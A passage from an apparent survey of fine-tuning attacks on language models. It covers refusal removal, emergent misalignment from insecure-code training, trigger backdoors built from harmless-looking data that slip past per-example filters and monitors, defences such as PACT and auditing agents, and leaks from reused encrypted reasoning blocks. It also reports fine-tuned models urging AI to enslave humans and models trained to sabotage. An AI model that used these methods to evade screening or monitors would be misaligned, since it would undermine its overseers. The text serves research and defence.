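The sum covers only the customer's examples, not the model's responses to other requests, so a Δ that keeps all the refusals and a Δ that removes them get the same score if they reproduce the customer's answers equally well. Although the objective does nothing to protect the earlier behavior, some of it usually survives in practice because training starts from the safety-trained weights and doesn't move them very far.

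### The first results, from 2023

Qi, who later led the 2024 study of the first few tokens of an answer, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's endpoint and Llama 2 7B Chat directly on harmful requests with harmful answers. The team tested the models on 330 other requests it had written, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

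| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. Weakening Llama 2's refusals took five updates to its weights. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples in the safety training of such models, so the researchers concluded that this training makes fairly superficial changes.

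Fine-tuning on ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained nothing openly harmful also raised the rate of harmful responses, from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2. A provider that only looks for harmful text in customers' files could miss such examples.

GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was no more resistant. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 340 harmful examples whose answers came from a weaker open-weight model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common safety training method.) The original model answered four of 59 test requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned model answered 56 (94.9%). The four requests that the original model answered were mild, such as tax advice and an article promoting gambling.

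The team estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing the requests. The training accounted for about $63, which was a guess because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

An attacker gains little if fine-tuning also makes the model much less capable, but GPT-4 kept nearly all its ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.820 to 0.813, and the largest drop on any of the five benchmarks was 0.030. The drops were this small even though GPT-4 had learned to comply from a weaker model's answers.

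The 94.9% rate somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the test requests came from the same two collections as the training requests, and the count included answers that helped but also advised against the act. The fine-tuned model directly answered 10 of 16 harder requests of other kinds. It answered the other six only after the researchers also manipulated the conversation, a tactic that did not work on the original GPT-4. Zhan and colleagues did this work as part of a testing project with OpenAI, which added some protections afterwards.

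### Losing refusals by accident

Most customers who fine-tune a model do not want to remove its refusals. A company might train a model to tutor high school students and assume that it is still as safe as the original. Qi and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning on three public data sets of ordinary instructions and answers, one of which involves images. The table again shows the share of harmful requests whose answers received the top score for harm.

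| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images) | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

These increases are much smaller than those from harmful data, and a customer who wasn't looking for them could easily miss them. After fine-tuning, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently weaker than refusals in other categories. More aggressive training settings generally weakened refusals further.

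*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a larger effect. OpenAI's filter blocked the researchers' harmful data sets for GPT-4, but harmless ones passed, and fine-tuning on them raised the model's average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. The comparison with Qi and colleagues' results is unreliable, though. In this study, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.33 before it trained on harmful examples, while Qi and colleagues measured 1.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same kind of scale. The two studies used different test requests, and a model's starting score evidently depends heavily on how a team measures it.

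Adding refusals to the training file can make safety part of the objective again. With 100 refusals alongside the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 refusals, and was no better with 1,000 (22.1%). None of these mixtures brought the rate back down to its level before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because the original safety training had used reinforcement learning as well as examples.

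### Why harmless data does this

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. The other is that the two goals conflict, because a file full of helpful answers trains the model to help, and refusing is the opposite of helping. The finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens also helps explain why so little new training is needed.

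Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, treat a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, so that training moves the point. They trained a model on harmful examples and called the line from its starting weights to its final weights the danger direction. Training on human preferences for safe answers gave them a safety direction. To check these directions, they moved the weights directly along each one. The model became less safe along the danger direction and safer along the safety direction.

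They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how far it had moved in each direction. It drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score, from a separate scoring model, fell only from about 5 to about 4 during the early, fast part of the drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. This fits the earlier idea of a "safety basin", a region around the trained weights in which small changes do little harm. The drift appeared in all three models they tested, with both Alpaca and Dolly, and grew with the size of the data set.

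I'd expect some of this drift from any training on example answers, whatever the answers say.

The danger direction also comes from that kind of training, but the safety direction comes from a different method, so the two can't be compared cleanly. Moving the weights along the danger direction makes a model less safe, but this doesn't show that the part of the direction shared with harmless training causes the effect.

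Wang and colleagues' more practical result came from scoring single examples. Each score was how far the example would push the weights along the danger direction, minus how far it would push them along the safety direction. They ranked the examples in each data set by score, took five groups of 1,000 from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each group. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on groups from Dolly, the rate of harmful answers was 79.8% for the riskiest group and 4.7% for the least risky. In 10 of 12 such comparisons, the rate fell at every step from the riskiest group to the least risky. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

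So a small part of an ordinary data set may cause most of the damage, though some of the examples in that part may not be so harmless. An off-the-shelf model that rates how safe each example looks separated the top and bottom groups by 43.8 percentage points on average, close to the new method's 49.9. It ranked the groups in between much less reliably. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use such scores to pick damaging data.

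### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, the danger was that a model would comply with harmful requests. In February 2025, a team led by Jan Betley reported a different problem, which they called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to behave badly in one narrow way began to give harmful answers to innocent questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account.

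The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans. In others, it gave violent or illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology.

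The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 but very low for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers excluded any that scored below 50 for coherence, according to their supplement.

Three control conditions help to narrow down the cause:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
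| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | Broad misalignment; the model usually still refuses harmful requests |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
| Answers to harmful requests | The model complies with harmful requests, without the broad misalignment |

The insecure code is identical in two of these conditions, so the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues think the change depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. It is malicious to slip a flaw into a stranger's program, but not to supply one on request, as a teacher might.

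The last row shows how this problem differs from the attacks of 2023. A provider that tests a fine-tuned model only with harmful requests could find that it still refuses most of them and miss the misalignment.

### What later studies found

Other teams reproduced the effect with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect by training GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and it was strongest when the test questions looked like the training data. Those sequences often included numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment passed from one model to another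 even after researchers had removed such numbers, leaving files in which no reader would find anything wrong.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the code experiment on four models. The table gives average alignment scores out of 100 on the same eight questions.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
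| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The drop after fine-tuning on insecure code is large in every row. But for Qwen3, fine-tuning on secure code caused a drop about a third as large, so a study without that control would have overestimated the effect of the insecure code.

One popular explanation for why a narrow lesson spreads is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its first training text, and the helpful assistant is only one of them. Code with hidden flaws suits a malicious character better, so training on it shifts the model toward that character. One team found evidence for this in a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, which became more active after such training. Costa and Vicente think the model also gets worse at keeping its characters distinct. When they gave GPT-4o different personas and a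 questionnaire about morals, extreme ratings rose from 19% of its answers to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the increase.

A second account is that models become generally bad because that solution is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that becoming generally bad fits the training data better, and is more stable, than becoming bad only at code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The effect doesn't seem to require safety training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model that had none.

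Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow training can cause misalignment, but describes the effect as much more brittle than earlier work implied and very sensitive to small properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to realign the models almost at once, mostly because of a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that they ranged from barely to highly susceptible, and that all eight became less coherent.

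Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The 20 percent rate comes from eight questions they selected, so it doesn't measure the share of a product's answers that would be harmful.

### Unsafe or just broken

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all, and a judge may mistake the damage for a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, made this objection in June. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on harmless tasks with checkable answers, and measured accuracy on the task as well as responses to 1,840 harmful requests. A safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses. These are some of the results for the most accurate version of each model:

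| Model | Training task | Accuracy before | After | Judged harmful before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School math problems | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | School math problems | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Multiple-choice science | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Multiple-choice science | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |

The rates in the two multiple-choice rows are inflated because Llama Guard judged many harmless replies unsafe. Training on multiple-choice questions had taught the models to answer with one letter, and they often answered harmful requests the same way, with a reply such as "C". By the earlier formula for a judge's errors, if none of the answers are harmful, the measured rate equals the judge's false positive rate.

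The results also depended on which requests were tested, how answers were scored, and when training stopped. After training on math problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on one set of requests and more often on another. Scoring answers for refusals and scoring them for harm sometimes led to different conclusions about whether the smallest model was getting better or worse. Safety also tended to decline early in training and then recover.

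The objection applies most strongly to accidental loss. Qi and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the harmless data, which is about when Vishnubhotla and colleagues found safety at its worst. Alpaca and Dolly call for answers in ordinary prose, so one-letter replies probably don't explain the 2023 figures, but a different stopping point or set of requests might have produced smaller figures. The results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues also conflict directly with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B became steadily less safe as it trained on Alpaca. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the same model gave fewer harmful answers as it trained on a version of that data. The two papers used different training settings and measures of safety, and neither shows which difference matters.

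The evidence for the deliberate attacks is stronger. Zhan and colleagues had a person judge the answers and showed that GPT-4 kept its abilities. The jump from 1.8% to around 90% in the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo is also far larger than most of the swings that Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute to measurement.

Emergent misalignment is somewhere in between. Betley and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, and Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss on MMLU in any of their four models. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that if a model becomes much less coherent, the answers that remain after excluding incoherent ones may be unrepresentative.

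Claims about defences need the same scrutiny. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after fine-tuning to keep them closer to the safety-trained model. The safest version lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers after science training from 3.6% to 3.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 67.7%. For Qwen3 8B on the same task, both accuracy and safety got worse.

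## Screening fine-tuning jobs and closing the endpoint

A company that sells fine-tuning can intervene at several stages. It can choose its customers, check their training files, change how the training works, test the finished model and monitor its use. Each stage gives the company different evidence.

| Stage | What the provider can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the customer | Identity, payment and past use | What the customer intends to train |
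| Screening the data | Every example in the file | Effects that come from the examples together |
| Changing the training | How far the model moves from the original | Changes in behavior that the method doesn't protect |
| Testing the finished model | Its answers to the test requests | Behavior that only other requests bring out |
| Monitoring use | Real requests and answers | Harm spread over exchanges that look innocent |

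OpenAI did little to restrict who could use fine-tuning for GPT-4o when it launched the feature in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), any developer on a paid plan could use it for $25 per million training tokens, and every organization got a million free tokens a day for the first month. The company said it ran automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI also screened training files and rejected a file if too many examples broke its usage policies, or if the file was designed to make the model break them.

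### Harm that no single example contains

A filter that reads one example at a time can stop a customer who uploads openly harmful text. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues showed that it could fail if the customer disguised the harmful content. But the disguises were odd enough to attract attention, and the researchers' own oversight model labelled 91.1% of the disguised exchanges "unclear" instead of good. Davies and colleagues later found that newer models could easily flag such exchanges as suspicious, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode them. A provider could therefore have dealt with this attack by rejecting any example its filter couldn't interpret.

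Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then built attacks in which every training example and every later exchange with the model was harmless. Every answer was one that the original model might plausibly have given, so the filter had nothing unusual to detect. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's API, the models still helped with harmful multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. The attacks got past OpenAI's screening and two stricter monitors that the researchers had added, even though those monitors caught the earlier attacks. The researchers conclude that a defender who judges examples and exchanges only one at a time cannot stop such attacks.

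The practical danger is harder to judge. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so this is a long way from getting a model to write out instructions. But the conclusion about filters doesn't depend on how much information gets through. If each example is something an honest customer might upload, a stricter threshold will mostly reject honest customers.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the harm can depend on the whole file. In the main experiment, the "harm" was only a habit of answering in German. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written while instructed to use German. The lists contained no German words, and every request for a list included the same name. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model ordinary questions that mentioned the name.

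| Training data | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| 5,000 of these lists | 0% |
| 30,000 clean lists | 0% |
| 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |

Each part of the file would pass a test by itself, but together they create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a request contains a trigger. Questions without the name still got answers in English. The number of training steps doesn't explain the result, because the model gave no German answers when the researchers trained it on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps.

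Clarke and colleagues offer the simplified hypothesis that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the first 5,000 examples, the name and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so either could be the cue for German. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the influence of German, which makes the name the better cue. This hypothesis doesn't explain why one other model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the habit without any clean data once it had enough examples with the name.

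The effect was smaller for misalignment, a trait that matters more. The researchers paired examples of a model gaming its grading criteria with a special system prompt, then measured how often models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that prompt. The rate was 4.3% for the original model, 6.7% for a model trained only on these examples, and 15.7% for a model trained on the examples mixed with four times as many clean ones. Under an ordinary system prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a general safety test would probably have missed the change. Except for an image classifier, all the experiments used two small open-weight models, and the researchers built the poisoned data sets themselves. Nobody has shown that the effect is as strong in a large commercial model.

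Even a better filter may miss the suspicious part of such a file. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a filter similar to those that Anthropic uses on its own training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the filter and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, even though the filter checked the text that caused the misalignment. The researchers call the test deliberately one-sided because they gave Claude the filter to practise against, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have.

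A provider could instead try to judge the training file as a whole. Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult because files can be very large and an attacker can add unrelated material. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing or standardizing features that show where each example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from several sources.

### Protecting refusals during training

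A provider that can't reliably recognize harmful training files can try to make fine-tuning less damaging. The simplest method is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, this reduced the damage but never eliminated it.

Mixing in good data may also hide a problem without removing it. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, of three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including adding benign data. All three suppressed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the training data. The newer experiments raise the possibility that data added by a provider supplies the contrast that strengthens a backdoor. However, general instruction data had a much weaker effect than closely matched data, and mathematics problems had none. The researchers didn't test refusals.

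Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tried to preserve the refusals directly, with a method called PACT. They first compared a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful questions and listed the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including ordinary parts of a refusal such as "cannot". When they raised the scores of these tokens in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, its attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised the scores of random tokens instead, the rate was 35.0%.

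PACT adds a penalty to the usual training loss, so that the customer's answers are no longer the only thing that counts:

L = L_task + λ × D

Here D is the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, averaged over the positions in the answer. It covers only the listed tokens, with more weight on those that safety training raised most. If fine-tuning doesn't change the relative probabilities of those tokens, the penalty stays small and the model can learn the customer's task freely. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength.

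During training, the original model predicts each token of the customer's answer from the tokens before it. If the answer is harmful, its opening weakens the original model's tendency to refuse, as in prefilling, and the original model's predictions become a poor guide for the new model. PACT therefore blends in a second prediction, which the original model makes from the answer so far without the customer's request.

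The researchers tested PACT on training files of 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after training on math problems and on sorting news stories by topic. The attack success rates come from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Training method | Math accuracy | Attack success after math | News accuracy | Attack success after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
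| None (original model) | 56.6% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Protecting the first few tokens | 56.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 73.7% | 44.5% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| AsFT | 80.5% | 48.0% | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

AsFT is designed to keep the weights inside the "safety basin" around their original values. PACT outperformed all the older methods in this comparison and kept nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate after math training was zero with PACT and 87.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. SafeLoRA also did well on that model (9.0%) but poorly on Gemma 2 9B (57.0%, against PACT's 14.5%). The effectiveness of the older methods seems to depend a lot on the model and the task, so a provider couldn't assume that a method that worked in one case would work on another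 model or task.

The paper's breakdown of the news results doesn't really support its title, which presents the small set of tokens as the main reason for the improvement. A penalty over the whole vocabulary left the attack success rate at 73.0%, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it only to 69.0%. Weighting the tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the prediction made without the customer's request produced the largest drop, to 10.5%. A final adjustment raised the rate slightly, to 13.5%, but improved the result on another test.

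Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues had found that it mistook one-letter replies for harmful ones after some kinds of training. That problem probably doesn't explain these results, because ordinary fine-tuning on the news file without harmful examples left the attack success rate at 8.0%, close to the original 7.0%. A more serious limitation is that the harmful examples came from a public collection of openly harmful requests, which ordinary screening has a fair chance of catching. The study doesn't show how PACT would handle a file in which every example looks harmless. A backdoor unrelated to refusing, such as the habit of answering in German, might not trigger the penalty at all.

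### Auditing the finished model

The provider can test the fine-tuned model regardless of what the training file looked like. A standard set of harmful requests can miss a backdoor, because the model may refuse all of them and comply only when a request resembles its training data. The best clues about which requests to try are in the training file.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to screen fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training file, question the fine-tuned model and the original side by side, and adapt a set of 330 harmful requests to what it found in the file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores above a threshold as detections. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safety guards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse some of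 the material.

The tests covered five harmless fine-tuning jobs and eight attacks from earlier research, including disguised data, backdoors and emergent misalignment. Each attack had evaded OpenAI's existing checks. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
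| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The file and its own questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The file, its own questions and adapted harmful requests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole file | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent with all the tools detected every attack at least some of the time. As expected, it had the most trouble with number lists written by a misaligned model, because the file holds almost no clues. The summaries helped it find small amounts of harmful data in large files, which it could easily miss by reading only a few examples.

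The 56.2% figure is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs (20 for each of five jobs), so a 1% false alarm rate is a single audit. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent with every tool detected only 6.2% of attacks, while the agent without the summaries detected 45.3%. One unlucky score can evidently change the ranking. Results were more stable when another agent reviewed ten audits. With only the training file and its own questions, this method detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

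Even a true false alarm rate of 1% would cause trouble on a busy service. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, then among 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 999 others, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. The provider would need people to review the flagged jobs, or it would turn away many honest customers. An attacker could also try again, unless the provider closed the account after the first detected attempt. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three got through would be 82%. In practice some attacks are much easier to detect than others, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to the chance of catching an attacker who picks one that is hard to detect.

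Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One harmless job taught the model Kashmiri, after which it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful. Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Flagging such a model is an error if the provider is looking for dishonest customers, but a useful warning if it wants to avoid serving unsafe models. Egler and colleagues also point out that a good enough auditor can get an unaltered model to misbehave and then wrongly attribute the misbehavior to fine-tuning.

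The researchers tried to distract the agent with misleading material in the training file and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker could succeed. They don't consider the agent ready for commercial use. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of research papers, summarizes a later study that found similar limits in audits of models trained to sabotage their developer. The audits caught the obvious saboteurs, but people had to read the transcripts, and automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage.

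### Monitoring the model in use

Unlike the earlier checks, monitoring does not require the provider to guess which request will set off a backdoor, because the attacker has to send it. Fine-tuning the main model leaves a separate safety classifier unchanged, so the classifier can still block a harmful answer that the fine-tuned model writes. A probe that reads the main model's internal activations is less independent, because fine-tuning may change those activations. The provider would presumably have to recheck the probe for each customer's model.

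But a monitor that judges one exchange at a time has the same weakness as a filter that judges one training example at a time. The attacks by Davies and colleagues evaded this kind of monitor because each exchange looked harmless. Linking exchanges over weeks of use might reveal a pattern, but a customer's real traffic contains many unrelated requests that could obscure it.

Monitoring also starts only once the model is in use. Egler and colleagues designed their audits to run before the customer receives the model, to keep dangerous models out of service. If a monitor detects harm only after several exchanges, the provider can close the account, but the model has already given the answers.

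### Training loss as a leak

Fine-tuning is mainly a way to control a model, but the service also returns information. The most useful number is the training loss, which customers can use to check whether the model is learning their examples. In a 2025 study of Google's fine-tuning interface, Labunets and colleagues found that attackers could use the reported loss to improve their attacks on the company's models.

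The loss is a side channel in the strict sense because Google published it for a different purpose. It contains some of the same information as logprobs, since both come from the model's token probabilities. A provider that removes logprobs from its ordinary API therefore still exposes some of this information if it reports an exact loss elsewhere. Less precise figures would reveal less, but honest customers need some measure of progress to know when to stop training or whether a file contains a mistake.

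### OpenAI winds down self-serve fine-tuning

In 2026 OpenAI began to withdraw the feature altogether. OpenAI announced the change to developers on 7 May and set out three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
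| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers of the self-serve platform |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. For many customers that will be soon, because GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last possible day may be able to use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

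OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompts are now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for removing prefilling.

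Others have suggested different motives. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, said on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for sellers and customers. On OpenAI's forum, one developer wondered whether the company wanted to save money (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*), and another thought it was short of computing power (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*). OpenAI did not mention misuse in its timeline or in the passages that Sawers quotes. Security could have played a part, given how many attacks researchers had demonstrated on this endpoint, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

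Closing the endpoint will stop new attacks of this kind on OpenAI's models. The gain in safety is probably modest, because the platform already didn't support the newer models. According to a developer in the second forum thread, by May 2026 customers could train only the GPT-4.1 models on example answers and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. An attacker could remove an older model's refusals this way, but not GPT-5.5's. Honest customers lose the platform too, and the 60-day rule in July applied whether or not a customer had misused it.

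Other companies had not followed by then. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI and Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to models from several companies. Those providers still need some combination of screening, protected training, audits and monitoring. Customers can also fine-tune open-weight models, and those who do so on their own machines don't have to submit the training file to anyone.

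## Hidden reasoning returned in encrypted form

The thinking block in the reply to the ant question contained only a long encoded signature, with no readable text. The signature contains the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the caller's program sends it back with the next request. In August 2026, researchers reported that they had recovered the reasoning from more than 300,000 such blocks, most of which other people had published without knowing what was in them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tied the blocks from their newest models to the conversations that produced them, mainly to prevent distillation.

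### Why providers hide the reasoning and then send it

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) write in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that a model's reasoning is often more sensitive than its answer, because it can include abandoned ideas, results from tools and private details about the user. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return this reasoning in readable form. If they did, competitors could train their own models on it, and users might find harmful information in it or learn how the model decides what to refuse.

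The model may still need its earlier reasoning on the next turn. An agent that pauses to wait for a search result, for example, works better if it still has the reasoning that led to the search. The provider could store the reasoning, but storage costs money, and some business customers require the provider to keep none of their data. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes two options. If OpenAI stores the conversation, the caller refers to it by an identifier. If OpenAI stores nothing, the reply includes the reasoning in encrypted form, and the caller keeps it and sends it back.

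### What authenticated encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, a standard method that hides a text from anyone without the secret key and also lets the holder of the key detect changes. If K is the key, M the reasoning, N a number used only once and A some extra information called associated data, the provider computes

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, M)

Here C is the encrypted text and T is a short tag. When the caller sends the block back, the provider recomputes the tag from K, N, A and C, and rejects the block if the result differs from T. Without K, a caller who alters C has practically no chance of producing a matching tag.

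A matching tag shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has changed it since. It ties the block to the current conversation only if A includes data specific to that conversation. If A is the same for everyone, a block will pass the check in any session, on any account and with any model that uses the same key. If A includes the account number and a code computed from the preceding conversation, the provider recomputes both from the new request, and a block from another account or conversation will fail.

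The cryptographer Matthew Green looked into this in May 2026 after an error message mentioned a signature in a thinking block. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones out of order, in other sessions and even on other accounts. He concluded that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. In one test, a number from the reasoning in one session appeared in an answer on a different account.

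Green could not get the models to reveal secrets that he had told them to keep, and he didn't present his results as a serious attack. When he reported them, OpenAI said it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might change its advice to developers. Green still recommended that both companies prevent encrypted reasoning blocks from working across sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say what harm might result. Panfilov's team had a working attack by early July.

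### What the blocks contained

Panfilov and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that encrypted reasoning blocks could be reused across sessions, users and models. Every Gemini model could use blocks from every other Gemini model. The Claude models could also use one another's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which only that model could use. The GPT-5.6 models could use one another's blocks and those of earlier generations, while the older GPT models accepted only their own. The researchers recovered readable reasoning from all three companies' blocks, and estimated that reading 10,000 long blocks would cost about $720.

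They then collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code, models and data. The sessions contained 315,320 blocks, which yielded 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys to paid services.

The model that labelled the blocks flagged 1,028 of them (0.3%) as containing a privacy leak. A session can have many blocks, and 328 of the sessions (4.9%) leaked at least one sensitive item. Much of the personal data came from benchmark tests that give the model an invented person's details, so the total of 367 overstates the harm to real people. But real users' sessions alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

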